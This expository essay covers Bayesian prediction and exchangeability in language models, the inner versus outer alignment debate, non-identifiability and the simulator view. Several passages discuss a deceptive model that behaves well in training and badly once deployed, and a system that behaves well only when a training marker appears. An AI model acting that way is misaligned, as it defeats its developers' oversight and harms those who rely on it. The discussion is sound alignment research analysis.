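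The predictions that Llama settled on were sometimes less accurate than its first guesses. On a set of common-sense questions, it was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took its most frequent answers from long runs without the five extra answers.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, asked how much log loss a model's sensitivity to order costs. Let $b$ be a Bayesian prediction that ignores order, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Then

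$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q^g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

where $J$ is never negative, and is zero if every order gives the same prediction. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.8 for the other. The model's average is exactly right, but someone who picks an order at random will have an expected extra loss of 0.036 bits.

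With 256 random coin tosses in the prompt, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. The researchers mixed in 1% uniform guessing to rule out infinite losses. After so many tosses, any sensible rule based on frequencies gives nearly the same prediction, so short prompts are more informative. After four tosses, the smaller model's average prediction was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian one than to the raw frequency, which gives zero probability to a side that hasn't come up yet.

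The loss due to order varied a great deal between tasks. On exam questions with eight worked examples, averaging the smaller Qwen model's predictions over 16 orders lowered the loss by only 0.0023 nats. On questions with several passages of evidence, averaging over orders of the passages lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for the same model and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chlon and colleagues conclude that a model can fail tests of exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. That fits Dawid's prequential principle, since the results of these tests depend partly on what the model would have predicted for orders that never occurred. But whether a model predicts as if it had a prior over hidden distributions also depends on its predictions for those other orders, so a low loss on one order can't establish that it does.

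### When order carries information

A model that fails these tests may be treating order as informative. For example, suppose twenty tosses alternate between heads and tails, ending in tails. A person who applies Laplace's rule separately to tosses after heads and tosses after tails gives the next toss a 10/11 probability of heads. If it lands heads, their following prediction will be 1/12, and if it lands tails, 10/12. The expected prediction is therefore about 0.15, far below the current 0.91. This violates the martingale property, yet the person is reasoning as a Bayesian with a prior over Markov chains. So failing the test rules out learning a hidden i.i.d. distribution, but not learning some other hidden process.

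Falck and colleagues go too far when they write that a model that violates the martingale property isn't following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". The chain rule guarantees a weaker kind of consistency for every language model. After 50 tosses, the model's probability that toss 60 will be heads must equal the average of its possible values after toss 51, weighted by the model's own probabilities for toss 51. A model that violates the martingale property still meets this requirement, even though it gives tosses 51 and 60 different probabilities of heads.

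*Martingale Score* (2025) tests something closer to this weaker requirement. It tracks a model's stated belief about one fixed question as the model reasons, and checks whether the starting belief predicts the direction of the change. If high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall, the model is entrenching its first opinion. Order can't justify this pattern, because the question stays the same throughout. However, badly calibrated starting beliefs can also make changes predictable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to AI agents and corrects for noise in the measured beliefs, because overestimating the first belief makes the later change look too low.

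The objection about order doesn't apply to every failure. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The company knows that the order of the patients doesn't matter. If the model's estimate of the drug's benefit depends on which patient it fills in first, the model is unsuitable for this task, even if its probabilities are coherent.

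Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that earlier studies also found violations of the martingale property in TabPFN, a transformer (the usual network design for language models) that makes predictions from tables of data. Order is an unlikely explanation here too. TabPFN's developers trained it on artificial tables, with the rows of each table drawn independently from one randomly chosen process, so it had no reason to learn that order matters. The likely cause is that training only approximates the ideal predictor. Fortini and colleagues propose weaker conditions that allow small drifts in opposite directions to cancel out. Under these conditions, predictions still settle on a limit that serves as the hidden distribution, and a small transformer trained on coin tosses appeared to meet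 them.

A better test would check whether a model's predictions depend on order when, and only when, order is relevant. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) does this with models trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of earlier trials carried no information. In the other, each trial depended on the previous response. The researchers shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction, which hardly changed the models' predictions in the first experiment but did change them in the second.

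Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to the positional information that tells a transformer where each token is. When they altered this information so that every example seemed to be in the same place, the smaller Qwen model's predictions for random tosses varied about 21 times less between orders, though the loss rose by 0.02 nats. In a task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. A general-purpose model needs positional information, so it may not be able to read text well without some sensitivity to irrelevant order.

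### Topics that survive scrambling

Some features of a document, such as its topic, hardly depend on word order. We can tell that a scrambled article is about hurricanes, though not what it says about them. In *Deep de Finetti* (2023), Zhang, McCoy and colleagues used this to look for hidden distributions inside language models. They concede that text isn't exchangeable, but argue that topic depends little enough on word order for de Finetti's theorem to be a useful guide.

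Researchers fitted a topic model to estimate each document's mix of topics. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict that mix from a language model's internal activations. With 20 topics, the best probe correctly identified the main topic of 62.9% of newsgroup posts and 88.5% of Wikipedia articles. Probes on an untrained GPT-2 identified 27.3% and 58.1%, which means that much of the accuracy on Wikipedia did not depend on the language model's training. In the newsgroup posts, the probes were also more accurate at points where the language model predicted the next word well.

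Zhang and colleagues checked whether a probe could succeed just by recognizing individual words. They trained small transformers on artificial documents from five topic models. A probe worked well only when the transformer had trained on documents from the same topic model as the documents being probed, so the transformer must have learned something about how words go together.

This shows that the activations contain information about topics, but not that the network predicts by averaging over hidden topics. The topics came from a statistical model that assumes exchangeable words, so the network may use different topics or none. For coin tosses, Chlon and colleagues replaced part of a Qwen model's activations with those from a prompt with different counts of heads and tails. This moved the prediction 85% to 88% of the way to the other prompt's prediction, so the network does use the counts.

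### Building the symmetry in

If exchangeability is useful, researchers can also try to impose it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, treat whole documents as the items because they don't expect tokens to be exchangeable. They argue that an exchangeable model already does Bayesian inference, without anyone specifying a prior. Researchers can then estimate the model's uncertainty about a hidden quantity by having it generate many possible futures and measuring how much they differ.

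Ye and colleagues tried three ways to encourage the symmetry: training on shuffled copies of the data, penalizing sensitivity to order, and changing the mask that controls which items the network can use for each prediction. The mask worked best. In a test with a known answer, it made the model's uncertainty much more accurate, with 41 times fewer parameters. The tasks were deliberately simple, so this doesn't mean a language model could be 41 times smaller.

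*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) found that this approach doesn't guarantee exchangeability. The masks make each prediction independent of the order of the earlier items, but that is also true of the rule that gives 0.9 to whichever side is ahead, which isn't exchangeable.

Other researchers change only how they use the model. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, want to separate uncertainty that more examples would remove from randomness that would remain. Their method assumes exchangeability, which they acknowledge language models often lack. They therefore average the model's predictions over several shuffles of the examples. Their method also adds extra questions, which they limit to ones that barely change the average prediction. The averaged predictions are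 more like a Bayesian's, but their symmetry comes from the researchers' shuffling and averaging, much as a shuffled corpus gets its symmetry from the developer.

### Reading a prior off a model

When a model does have the right symmetry, we can recover its implied prior as we did for Laplace's rule, by letting it generate long sequences and recording where the frequencies settle. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) does this with small transformers trained on artificial data. For each training sequence, a program drew a hidden task from a prior and generated the sequence from that task. For one transformer, each task was a coin whose probability of "1" was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When this transformer generated sequences from an empty prompt, their long-run frequencies were spread almost evenly over that range. After a prompt with 5 ones and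 27 zeros, the frequencies closely matched the correct Bayesian distribution, which has a mean of 6/34.

The method also works for Markov exchangeable sequences, where one counts how often each item follows another. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, extend the mathematics to hidden processes with a memory of any fixed length. They assume the transformer's predictions are a weighted average over such processes, and note that a real trained transformer only approximates this. When Aswadi and colleagues gave one model examples unlike its training data, the distribution they recovered matched neither of the two Bayesian answers they had calculated, and they couldn't tell whether the model or the method was at fault. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on large language models.

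They also varied the number of hidden tasks. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own proportions of 12 kinds of ball. The researchers drew a fixed list of urns from a smooth prior and generated all the training sequences from urns on the list. The ideal predictor for these data assigns probability only to those urns. With eight urns, the transformer's implied prior matched the list. With many more, the distribution they recovered after a prompt moved toward the one implied by the smooth prior, which allows for every possible urn, including those not on the list.

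With 32 urns, the transformer's predictions first resembled those from the smooth prior and, later in training, those from the list. The data came from the same source throughout, so the hidden distributions that a model seems to be learning about can depend on how long its developers train it.

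## When is a predictor aligned with its training objective?

Researchers use "aligned" in two senses. An AI system is aligned with people if, roughly, it doesn't do things we would judge to be harmful. It is aligned with its training objective if it does well on the measure that training is meant to minimize. A system can be aligned in either sense without being aligned in the other. For example, a model that perfectly predicts a corpus of fraudulent emails is aligned with its objective, but its output would mostly help people commit fraud.

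A language model's training objective is an average log loss, so whether a predictor is aligned with it depends on what the loss is averaged over. That could be the corpus, the developer's sampler, a larger population of text or a random process behind the text, and a predictor that is ideal for one of these can be poor for another. Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to define alignment in general.

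### Perfect training and infinite data

The usual terms come from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who worried about trained models that pursue goals of their own. They called a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal a mesa-optimizer, its goal the mesa-objective, and the quantity that training optimizes the base objective. In November 2020, Hubinger defined two kinds of alignment in these terms:

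- An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. This means that the model would do nothing we'd judge to be dangerous if it pursued its apparent goal without making mistakes.
- A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if perfect pursuit of its mesa-objective would have acceptable results by the standard of the base objective.

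*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* objects that a base objective ranks whole systems, whereas a mesa-objective ranks the actions open to one system, so it is unclear what it would mean for the two to agree on a set of data. Hubinger also mentioned a looser version of inner alignment, which requires only that the trained model do well by the base objective. This version avoids the objection. It also covers models that predict without having goals, so it is more useful here.

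One reader asked Hubinger which distribution the infinite data came from. He added a footnote saying he meant a model with optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked whether he meant every data point it *could* ever encounter, since a model only ever encounters a finite number of them and memorizing those would otherwise be enough. Hubinger replied that he meant only the inputs the model actually receives at some point, because what it could encounter depends on a counterfactual and is harder to define. Another commenter thought this didn't answer Ngo. If memorizing always gives a perfect loss, and a model that merely memorizes is never intent aligned, then no objective can be outer aligned, because the definition requires every optimal model to be intent aligned.

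This dispute is about two of the candidates for the data distribution. The data a model could encounter include texts that nobody will ever write, so specifying them requires something like a random process. The data it actually encounters are a finite population of text, for which the ideal predictor is a lookup table.

Hubinger could reply that a table covering every input the model will ever receive, including in use, would never give a bad answer in practice, so its failures on other inputs wouldn't matter. But for a next-token predictor, this ideal amounts to knowing in advance what everyone will write. It is also undefined for much of what a chatbot does. When the model writes its own reply, no recorded text follows the prompt, so there is no token on which to calculate the log loss.

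### Are inner failures really outer failures?

Hubinger published his definitions shortly after a long online argument with John Wentworth. Wentworth (2020) claimed in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that if training fully optimizes its objective, every failure to generalize from training to deployment (actual use) is an outer alignment failure. His main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproducing in an environment without contraceptive pills. Wanting such pills didn't reduce reproduction there, but it does now. Evolution's objective was reproduction in the ancestral environment, which differs from reproduction in the modern one.

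He also gives the argument in symbols. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the expectation is over the training distribution. Suppose training produces a system that behaves badly. If its policy is optimal in this sense, the objective is at fault. If it isn't optimal, training failed to optimize fully. Inner alignment is then a separate problem only when training falls short, for example because a mesa-optimizer exploits a weakness in the training method.

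The argument also applies to predictors if we replace the reward with minus the log loss. In the two-year pool of coin reports, the share of "heads" fell from 70% in the first year to 54% in the second. A developer who trains a constant predictor on the first year gets one that always assigns "heads" a probability of 0.70. On the second year, it loses an average of 1.077 bits per report, while the best constant predictor would lose 0.995. Training did minimize the objective, so on Wentworth's account the problem is the objective itself, which averaged over the wrong year.

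Ngo objected that no training environment is identical to the world in which people use a system, so this definition would make practically every problem an outer alignment problem. He suspected that Wentworth took "objective" to mean a function plus an environment, while Ngo meant only the function.

Wentworth's usage makes more sense for language models. Nearly all developers use the same function in pretraining, log loss, so if the data weren't part of the objective, nearly all language models would have the same objective. A coin predictor that learned from the first year and one that learned from the second would also share an objective, which would give no basis for preferring either. But Ngo is right that the resulting category is very broad, so calling a failure "outer" in Wentworth's sense gives little information about its cause.

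The same failure can be classed as outer or inner depending on which data count. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well throughout training and gets the best possible score, but behaves badly once people rely on it. Wentworth calls this an outer failure, because the training objective gave the best possible score to a bad system. Hubinger calls it an inner failure, because his infinite data include the data from deployment, on which a deceptive model must eventually do something bad, so it can't be optimal.

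### A quarter or 98 percent

A commenter who supported Hubinger's approach said "infinite data" meant having all the inputs from both training and deployment. Wentworth replied that this leaves open how much of the data comes from each. Training could supply a quarter of the data or 98% of it, and the optimal strategy would differ between the two cases. Even with infinite data from both, the share from deployment could shrink toward zero, and the optimum would then be whatever is best for training alone.

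Suppose 70% of the coin reports in training are "heads", but only 54% in deployment are. If a quarter of the data comes from training, the best constant prediction is 0.58. If 98% does, it is about 0.70. On the deployment reports, predicting 0.58 loses 0.005 bits per report more than predicting 0.54 would, and predicting 0.70 loses 0.078 more. Even unlimited reports in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the best prediction depends on those proportions.

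Hubinger answered that proportions don't matter in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, because a perfect loss requires the right answer on every example, however rare. Wentworth pointed out that this works only if identical inputs always have identical answers. He gave the example of a system that predicts cancer from medical scans. In a finite dataset, no two scans are exactly alike, so a system can get every one right. With infinite data, identical scans would come from some patients with cancer and some without, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine who has it. The system would have to rely on how often each scan came with cancer, and that frequency can differ between training and deployment.

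Both cases occur in text. A long context usually appears once in a corpus, with one continuation, so Hubinger's reply holds for a lookup table. The reply fails for the first few words of a document and for the coin reports, in which the same words precede "heads" and "tails". Wentworth also noted that real learners can't treat every input separately. If a network treats two different contexts as alike, it has to trade off accuracy between them as if they were identical. Any model that generalizes does this constantly, so the proportions in its training data matter even if no context repeats.

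Hubinger said he wanted a definition that covered only the objective, not generalization. Wentworth thought a definition can't separate the two if it works only where generalization isn't a problem. Others divided the problem differently. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, favoured specifying the data in both halves.

| Who | Outer alignment | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, at first | Every system that does well in training does well in deployment | Training may fail to optimize fully |
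| Hubinger | The objective favours good behaviour, given infinite data | The trained model may do badly by the objective |
| Ngo | The objective, or a natural extension of it, doesn't reward the bad behaviour | A mesa-optimizer may choose the bad behaviour to further its own goals, or the model may simply not be robust |
| Shah | The objective favours good behaviour on the training data | The trained model may behave badly on the deployment data |

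Shah's main complaint about Hubinger's version was that "infinite data" seems to mean all possible distributions, so showing that an objective is outer aligned requires considering every situation that could arise. Under Shah's own version, outer alignment depends on behaviour on data that developers have, so they can check it. He added that only behaviour in deployment matters in the end, so a poor objective wouldn't matter if the model behaved well there for some other reason.

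For predictors, Shah's version is the most useful of the four because it turns inner and outer alignment into losses that someone could measure on specified text. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends deciding explicitly which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. Wentworth eventually accepted that the others' definitions were reasonable, though he found the names misleading. He restated his argument to say that outer alignment, full optimization and no generalization error together guarantee alignment.

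### Four predictors and four targets

Whether a predictor counts as aligned depends on the choice of data, even when it outputs only a single number. For the coin reports, the ideal constant prediction is 0.70 for the corpus of ten reports, 0.667 for someone who applies Laplace's rule to that corpus, 0.62 for the pool of 1,000 and 0.50 for the fair coin.

The table shows each prediction's excess loss in bits per report. Excess loss is the prediction's average log loss minus the lowest average log loss that any constant prediction could achieve for that target. A prediction counts as aligned here if its excess loss is at most 0.01 bits.

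| Prediction for "heads" | Corpus (0.70) | Laplace belief (0.667) | Pool (0.62) | Fair coin (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0, aligned | 0.004, aligned | 0.021, not aligned | 0.126, not aligned |
| 0.667 | 0.004, aligned | 0, aligned | 0.007, aligned | 0.085, not aligned |
| 0.62 | 0.020, not aligned | 0.007, aligned | 0, aligned | 0.043, not aligned |
| 0.50 | 0.119, not aligned | 0.082, not aligned | 0.042, not aligned | 0, aligned |

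Whether a prediction is aligned depends on the tolerance as well as the target. If we allow 0.05 bits, a prediction of 0.62 is aligned with all four targets. If we allow only 0.001 bits, each prediction is aligned only with its own target.

Whether the excess loss is zero depends on which other predictors we compare against. Compared with a predictor that had memorized the order of the ten reports, the 0.70 predictor has an excess loss of 0.881 bits on the corpus, so it would not count as aligned. This is a small example of Ngo's point about memorizing.

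Alignment also depends on the loss function. If we count wrong guesses instead of using log loss, and each predictor guesses the side it gives the higher probability, then the predictors that give heads a probability of 0.70, 0.667 and 0.62 all guess heads every time. Each is wrong on 38% of the pool, and no constant guess does better, so all three are perfectly aligned with the pool.

### Errors that hardly affect the average

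Suppose that everyone agreed on one distribution $p$ over documents of $n$ tokens. A predictor's excess loss per token would then have a definite value, which the chain rule divides among contexts:

$$\frac{1}{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{c} p(c)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $c$ runs over all contexts, $p(c)$ is the probability that a document begins with $c$, and the divergence on the right measures the error in predicting the next token after $c$. The formula weights each error by how often the context occurs.

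If a context $c$ has probability zero, its error has no weight. The error is also undefined, because the correct probability of token $v$ after $c$ is the probability of $c$ followed by $v$, divided by the probability of $c$, which here is 0/0. A language model still outputs probabilities after such a context, but $p$ gives no correct values to compare them with.

Predictions in very rare contexts are almost as unconstrained. Suppose that a group of contexts accounts for one in a billion token positions, and that the predictor's error there averages 20 bits. If only one continuation is correct, an error of 20 bits means that the predictor gives it a probability of about one in a million. Yet these errors add only 0.00000002 bits per token to the average loss. A test on 10,000 held-out documents of 1,356 tokens each would have less than a 2% chance of including such a context. The increase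 in expected loss is also hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the typical sampling error of 0.005 nats in the held-out test described earlier.

A context that is rare in $p$ can be common in use, because anyone who discovers it can type it as often as they like. Wentworth similarly argued against Hubinger that a model might misbehave only on data that are rare in training but common in deployment.

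### Equal loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that minimizing log loss can't by itself explain what is most interesting about language models, because models with practically the same loss can behave very differently. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if even unlimited data couldn't determine it.

Researchers trained a transformer on an artificial language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". The numbers of a's and b's must match, and no a can follow a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in this language, but a model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

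Given eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule, the transformer made the numbers match 43.7% of the time, on average over 20 training runs. An untrained model never did. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term, using examples that encouraged matching the numbers in one model and discouraged it in the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss on the language, but the proportion of matching completions varied widely. The test loss therefore can't explain why the first model followed the rule. Reizinger and colleagues attribute its success to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some predictors rather than others with the same loss.

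They also prove a result for prompts that are possible but very unlikely. Suppose that $p$ is a mixture of hidden processes of a kind for which earlier researchers had proved that an ideal predictor learns tasks from examples in its prompt. For any $\epsilon > 0$ and any sufficiently long prompt, there is a model whose divergence from $p$ is at most $\epsilon$ but whose top answer to the prompt is wrong. This model matches $p$ except after a few prompts of this form, where the probabilities of the two most likely answers are swapped. Long prompts of this form are so improbable that the swap adds almost nothing to the divergence.

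This proves that such models exist, but not that training would ever find one. Trained models do learn from examples in their prompts. Reizinger and colleagues take this as a reason to study inductive bias, since a low loss alone doesn't explain the ability.

Alignment with the pretraining objective doesn't determine how a model will respond to later training. Even two networks with identical outputs on every input can respond differently. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its outputs. Further pretraining moved the larger network to different settings with the same pretraining loss, but accuracy after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) differed by 10%.

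### A coin that matches neither hypothesis

The online research note *A Research Question* gives a simple example of the same problem. A model trains on sequences of heads and tails. In half of the sequences, each symbol is heads with probability 2/3, and in the other half, with probability 1/3. (The note uses pictures of a rainbow and a unicorn instead of heads and tails, and doesn't assume that the two kinds of sequence are equally common.) What will the model predict in a sequence where half the symbols are heads?

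An ideal Bayesian predictor starts by giving equal weight to the two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 2/3 and that it is 1/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $2^{h-t}$ to 1. After 510 heads and 490 tails, the odds are about a million to one, and the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.667. Laplace's rule gives 0.510. If the symbols come from a fair coin, the expected loss on the next symbol is 1.085 bits for the Bayesian prediction and almost exactly 1 bit for Laplace's rule.

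Like Skyrms's dogmatist, the Bayesian predictor never learns the true chance. It would correctly predict 1/2 if the weights stayed equal, but Bayes' rule changes them with each toss. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least six about 87% of the time, which puts the odds at 64 to 1 or more in favor of one of the two wrong hypotheses.

The training objective gives no practical reason to prefer either answer. Sequences of 1,000 symbols with exactly 510 heads have a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ in the training distribution, so none will appear in training. On such a sequence, the model could keep using Bayes' rule, switch to something like Laplace's rule or produce nonsense, and its expected training loss would be the same to more than twenty decimal places. We need experiments to find out which of these a real network does, and the test by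 Aswadi, Ma and Wei with unfamiliar examples was inconclusive.

### Green until 2027

Nelson Goodman posed an older version of this problem in the mid-twentieth century and invented the word "grue" for it. Neth (2026) works it out with probabilities in *Gruesome predictions*. Suppose we are about to look at two emeralds, each either green or blue. An emerald is grue if it is green and we see it first, or blue and we see it second. An emerald is bleen if it is blue and we see it first, or green and we see it second.

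If we consider zero, one and two green emeralds equally likely, then seeing a green one raises the probability that the next is green from 1/2 to 2/3. But starting from the same ignorance and following the same recipe, we could just as well consider zero, one and two grue emeralds equally likely. Seeing a green emerald then lowers the probability that the next is green to 1/3, because the first was grue and we now expect another grue one, which would be blue.

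Exchangeability rules out the strange prior only if we describe the emeralds as green and blue. With three emeralds, and "grue" now meaning green if seen first and blue if seen later, that prior gives green-blue-blue a probability of 1/4 and blue-blue-green a probability of 1/12. These are the same colours in a different order, so the prior isn't exchangeable. If we describe the emeralds as grue and bleen instead, the strange prior is exchangeable and the ordinary one isn't. De Finetti's theorem applies equally to both descriptions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

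Neth suggests a reason for preferring green that doesn't depend on our vocabulary. If we draw emeralds at random and their colours are unrelated to when we look at them, every order of the same colours should be equally likely. He acknowledges that a subjectivist may see no objective way to decide between the two.

We can also construct a grue-like predictor of text. Suppose every coin report carries a date, and all the reports in the pool are from before 2027. One predictor gives "heads" a probability of 0.62 whatever the date, while another gives it 0.62 before 2027 and 0.38 from 2027 on. They have the same loss on every report in the pool, so no test on held-out reports from the pool can distinguish them. Shuffling gives us Neth's reason for ignoring a report's position in the file, but it doesn't show that the date printed on the report is irrelevant.

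A commenter on Wentworth's post described an even simpler case. If someone adds a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input, a system can learn to behave well only when it sees a 0. Real text contains many such marks, including dates, product names and chat prompt formatting.

Even if there is a true distribution, we can't tell from data before 2027 which of the two predictors would match it afterwards. Nearly everyone would expect the ordinary predictor to, and real networks probably would learn that one, since a rule that ignores the date is simpler. But we expect this because of what we know about coins and networks, not because of the loss.

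### What a low loss does guarantee

Minimizing the loss still achieves a good deal. In December 2025, Cao and Vempala proved that under certain conditions, a model with minimal next-token loss produces text that no test of limited size can tell apart from its source. Such a test, which they call a distinguisher, sees the beginning of a document and the next $k$ tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 if those tokens contain a mistake in arithmetic, for instance. The test's advantage is

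$$a(d, p, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[d_i(x) \mid x_{<i} = y_{<i}\big] - d_i(y)\Big)\right]$$

where $y$ is a document from the source $p$, and $d_i$ is the test's output when the continuation starts at position $i$. The inner expectation is over continuations that the model $q$ writes after the same beginning. If the test finds mistakes in 8% of the model's continuations and 3% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.05.

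A small enough divergence rules out large advantages directly. Cao and Vempala show that the advantage is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

With an excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token and $k = 10$, the bound is about 0.022. But real models aren't known to be that close to any source. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, better training could remove 0.16 nats per token. If we take that as the excess loss, the bound is 0.89, which excludes almost nothing.

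Cao and Vempala's main theorem avoids this problem by turning any successful test into a better model. Suppose a test has advantage $\alpha$. We can divide the text into blocks of $k$ tokens, multiply the model's probability for each block by $e^{-\alpha}$ if the test marks that block with a 1, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that this lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token when the blocks are suitably placed. They also show how to build the test into the network without making it much larger.

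So if the best slightly larger network improves on the best network of the present size by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no test of the given size can have an advantage above $\epsilon$ against the present network. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the loss can fall by this much at most about 47,000 times, because it starts no higher than the loss of a uniform guess and can't go below zero. If developers choose the starting size at random from a range ten times as long, then with probability at least 0.9 they need to try only two sizes, and they don't need to know what the tests are.

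The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The documents come from one fixed distribution $p$, and training minimizes the expected loss under $p$, not the loss on a finite corpus. Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents this would take in practice.
- Training finds the best network of a given size. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small improvements and doesn't guarantee this.
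- The networks are recurrent neural networks, which read a text step by step and carry a memory forward. Most large language models are transformers.
- The tests have limited size and running time, and look at only $k$ tokens after the beginning they receive.

The network's size grows only polynomially with $k$ and doesn't depend on document length, but its running time can grow exponentially. Cao and Vempala think this exponential growth is unavoidable for some sources. In the earlier example of prime factors, a small test can check the answer, but nobody knows a fast general way to find it, so the model may have to run for a very long time.

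The proof works for any $p$, so it doesn't require a true distribution. If we take $p$ to be the frequencies in a finite pool of documents, a large enough model could pass every test by memorizing the pool.

The theorem is also consistent with the examples of non-identifiability. The advantage is an average over beginnings of documents drawn from $p$, so a test that looks for errors only in contexts that make up a billionth of all positions can't have an advantage of more than a billionth. A model trained on strings like "aabb" can pass every test in the theorem and still predict anything after "abaa". Low loss ensures that a model imitates its source well in contexts that the source commonly produces, but it doesn't ensure this off-distribution, on inputs that are absent or very rare in the data.

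### Stating the claim in full

A claim that a predictor is aligned with its training objective becomes definite once it specifies a loss $L$, the data $D$ over which to average it, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The predictor $q$ is then aligned if

$$L_D(q) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L_D(r) \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rival predictors. For example, the prediction of 0.667 is aligned with log loss over the pool of 1,000 coin reports, to within 0.01 bits, among constant predictors. Anyone with the pool can check this, whatever they think about the existence of a true distribution.

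A realist can let $D$ be the true distribution and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of all predictors. The minimum loss is then the entropy of text, so we can test a claim of alignment only as well as we can estimate that entropy, and our estimates differ by more than most of the improvements that developers care about. If $D$ is a finite dataset and $\mathcal{R}$ still contains every predictor, a lookup table achieves the minimum and every useful model fails the test. A practical claim therefore needs a narrower comparison, such as with other models trained on the same corpus, using held-out documents that none of them saw.

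Average loss can hide large errors in rare contexts. If $D$ is all text, a 20-bit error in one context out of a billion is within almost any tolerance. If $D$ contains only such contexts, the excess loss is 20 bits per token and the predictor clearly fails. Developers who care how a model handles a certain kind of prompt should therefore measure its loss on those prompts separately. If no recorded text follows such prompts, someone first has to write the continuations the model should predict, and their choices become part of the objective.

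## What becomes of the claims that language models are simulators, predictors or imitators?

Researchers disagree about what kind of system next-token training produces. Some call a language model a simulator because it can continue almost any scene it is given. Others call it a predictor, or merely an imitator of the people who wrote its training text. Many of these claims concern an ideal model that has fully met its training objective, so they depend on which data the objective covers.

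### Running a model forward

The simulator view became popular among AI safety researchers in 2022. Its supporters note that people generate text by running a model forward one token at a time. They compare the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things that obey those laws. A story can include a thief and a detective with opposite goals without the model having either goal. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues largely accept this point in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

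So far, the view doesn't require a true distribution. The chain rule turns any model's next-token probabilities into a distribution over whole texts, even if the model is an untrained network that produces gibberish.

Supporters of the stronger claim, which concerns what a trained model simulates, say that the training objective is optimal Bayesian inference with the training distribution as the prior, and that a model is a simulator to the extent that it is inner aligned with this objective. If the training distribution is the corpus, the ideal predictor is a lookup table, and sampling from it only reproduces stored documents. But supporters mean that a model can simulate new characters in new situations, so they need a distribution that also covers texts nobody has written.

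A probability distribution can come from a random process or from someone's beliefs. If a person applies Laplace's rule to the ten coin reports, seven of which say "heads", the probability that the next two reports both say "heads" is 8/12 × 9/13, or 0.46. It would be 0.38 if the reports were independent with a fixed "heads" rate of 0.62. Using Laplace's rule to generate further reports simulates a process picked at random from those the person considers possible. That process may be quite unlike the one that produced the reports.

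We can therefore keep the simulator claim without a true distribution if we treat the prior as the model's own. The model then generates texts that are plausible under this implicit prior, but they don't necessarily show how the internet would have continued.

The condition about inner alignment is harder to keep, because models with the same loss can continue the same unfamiliar scene in different ways. Supporters acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that we don't know the true rule behind most datasets.

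### Changing the board inside a network

A network that predicts a known process well may still not work like a simulator of it. A conventional simulator keeps track of a state, such as the positions of pieces on a board, and lets users change it. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) tested whether they could make such changes in trained transformers by altering the models' internal activations.

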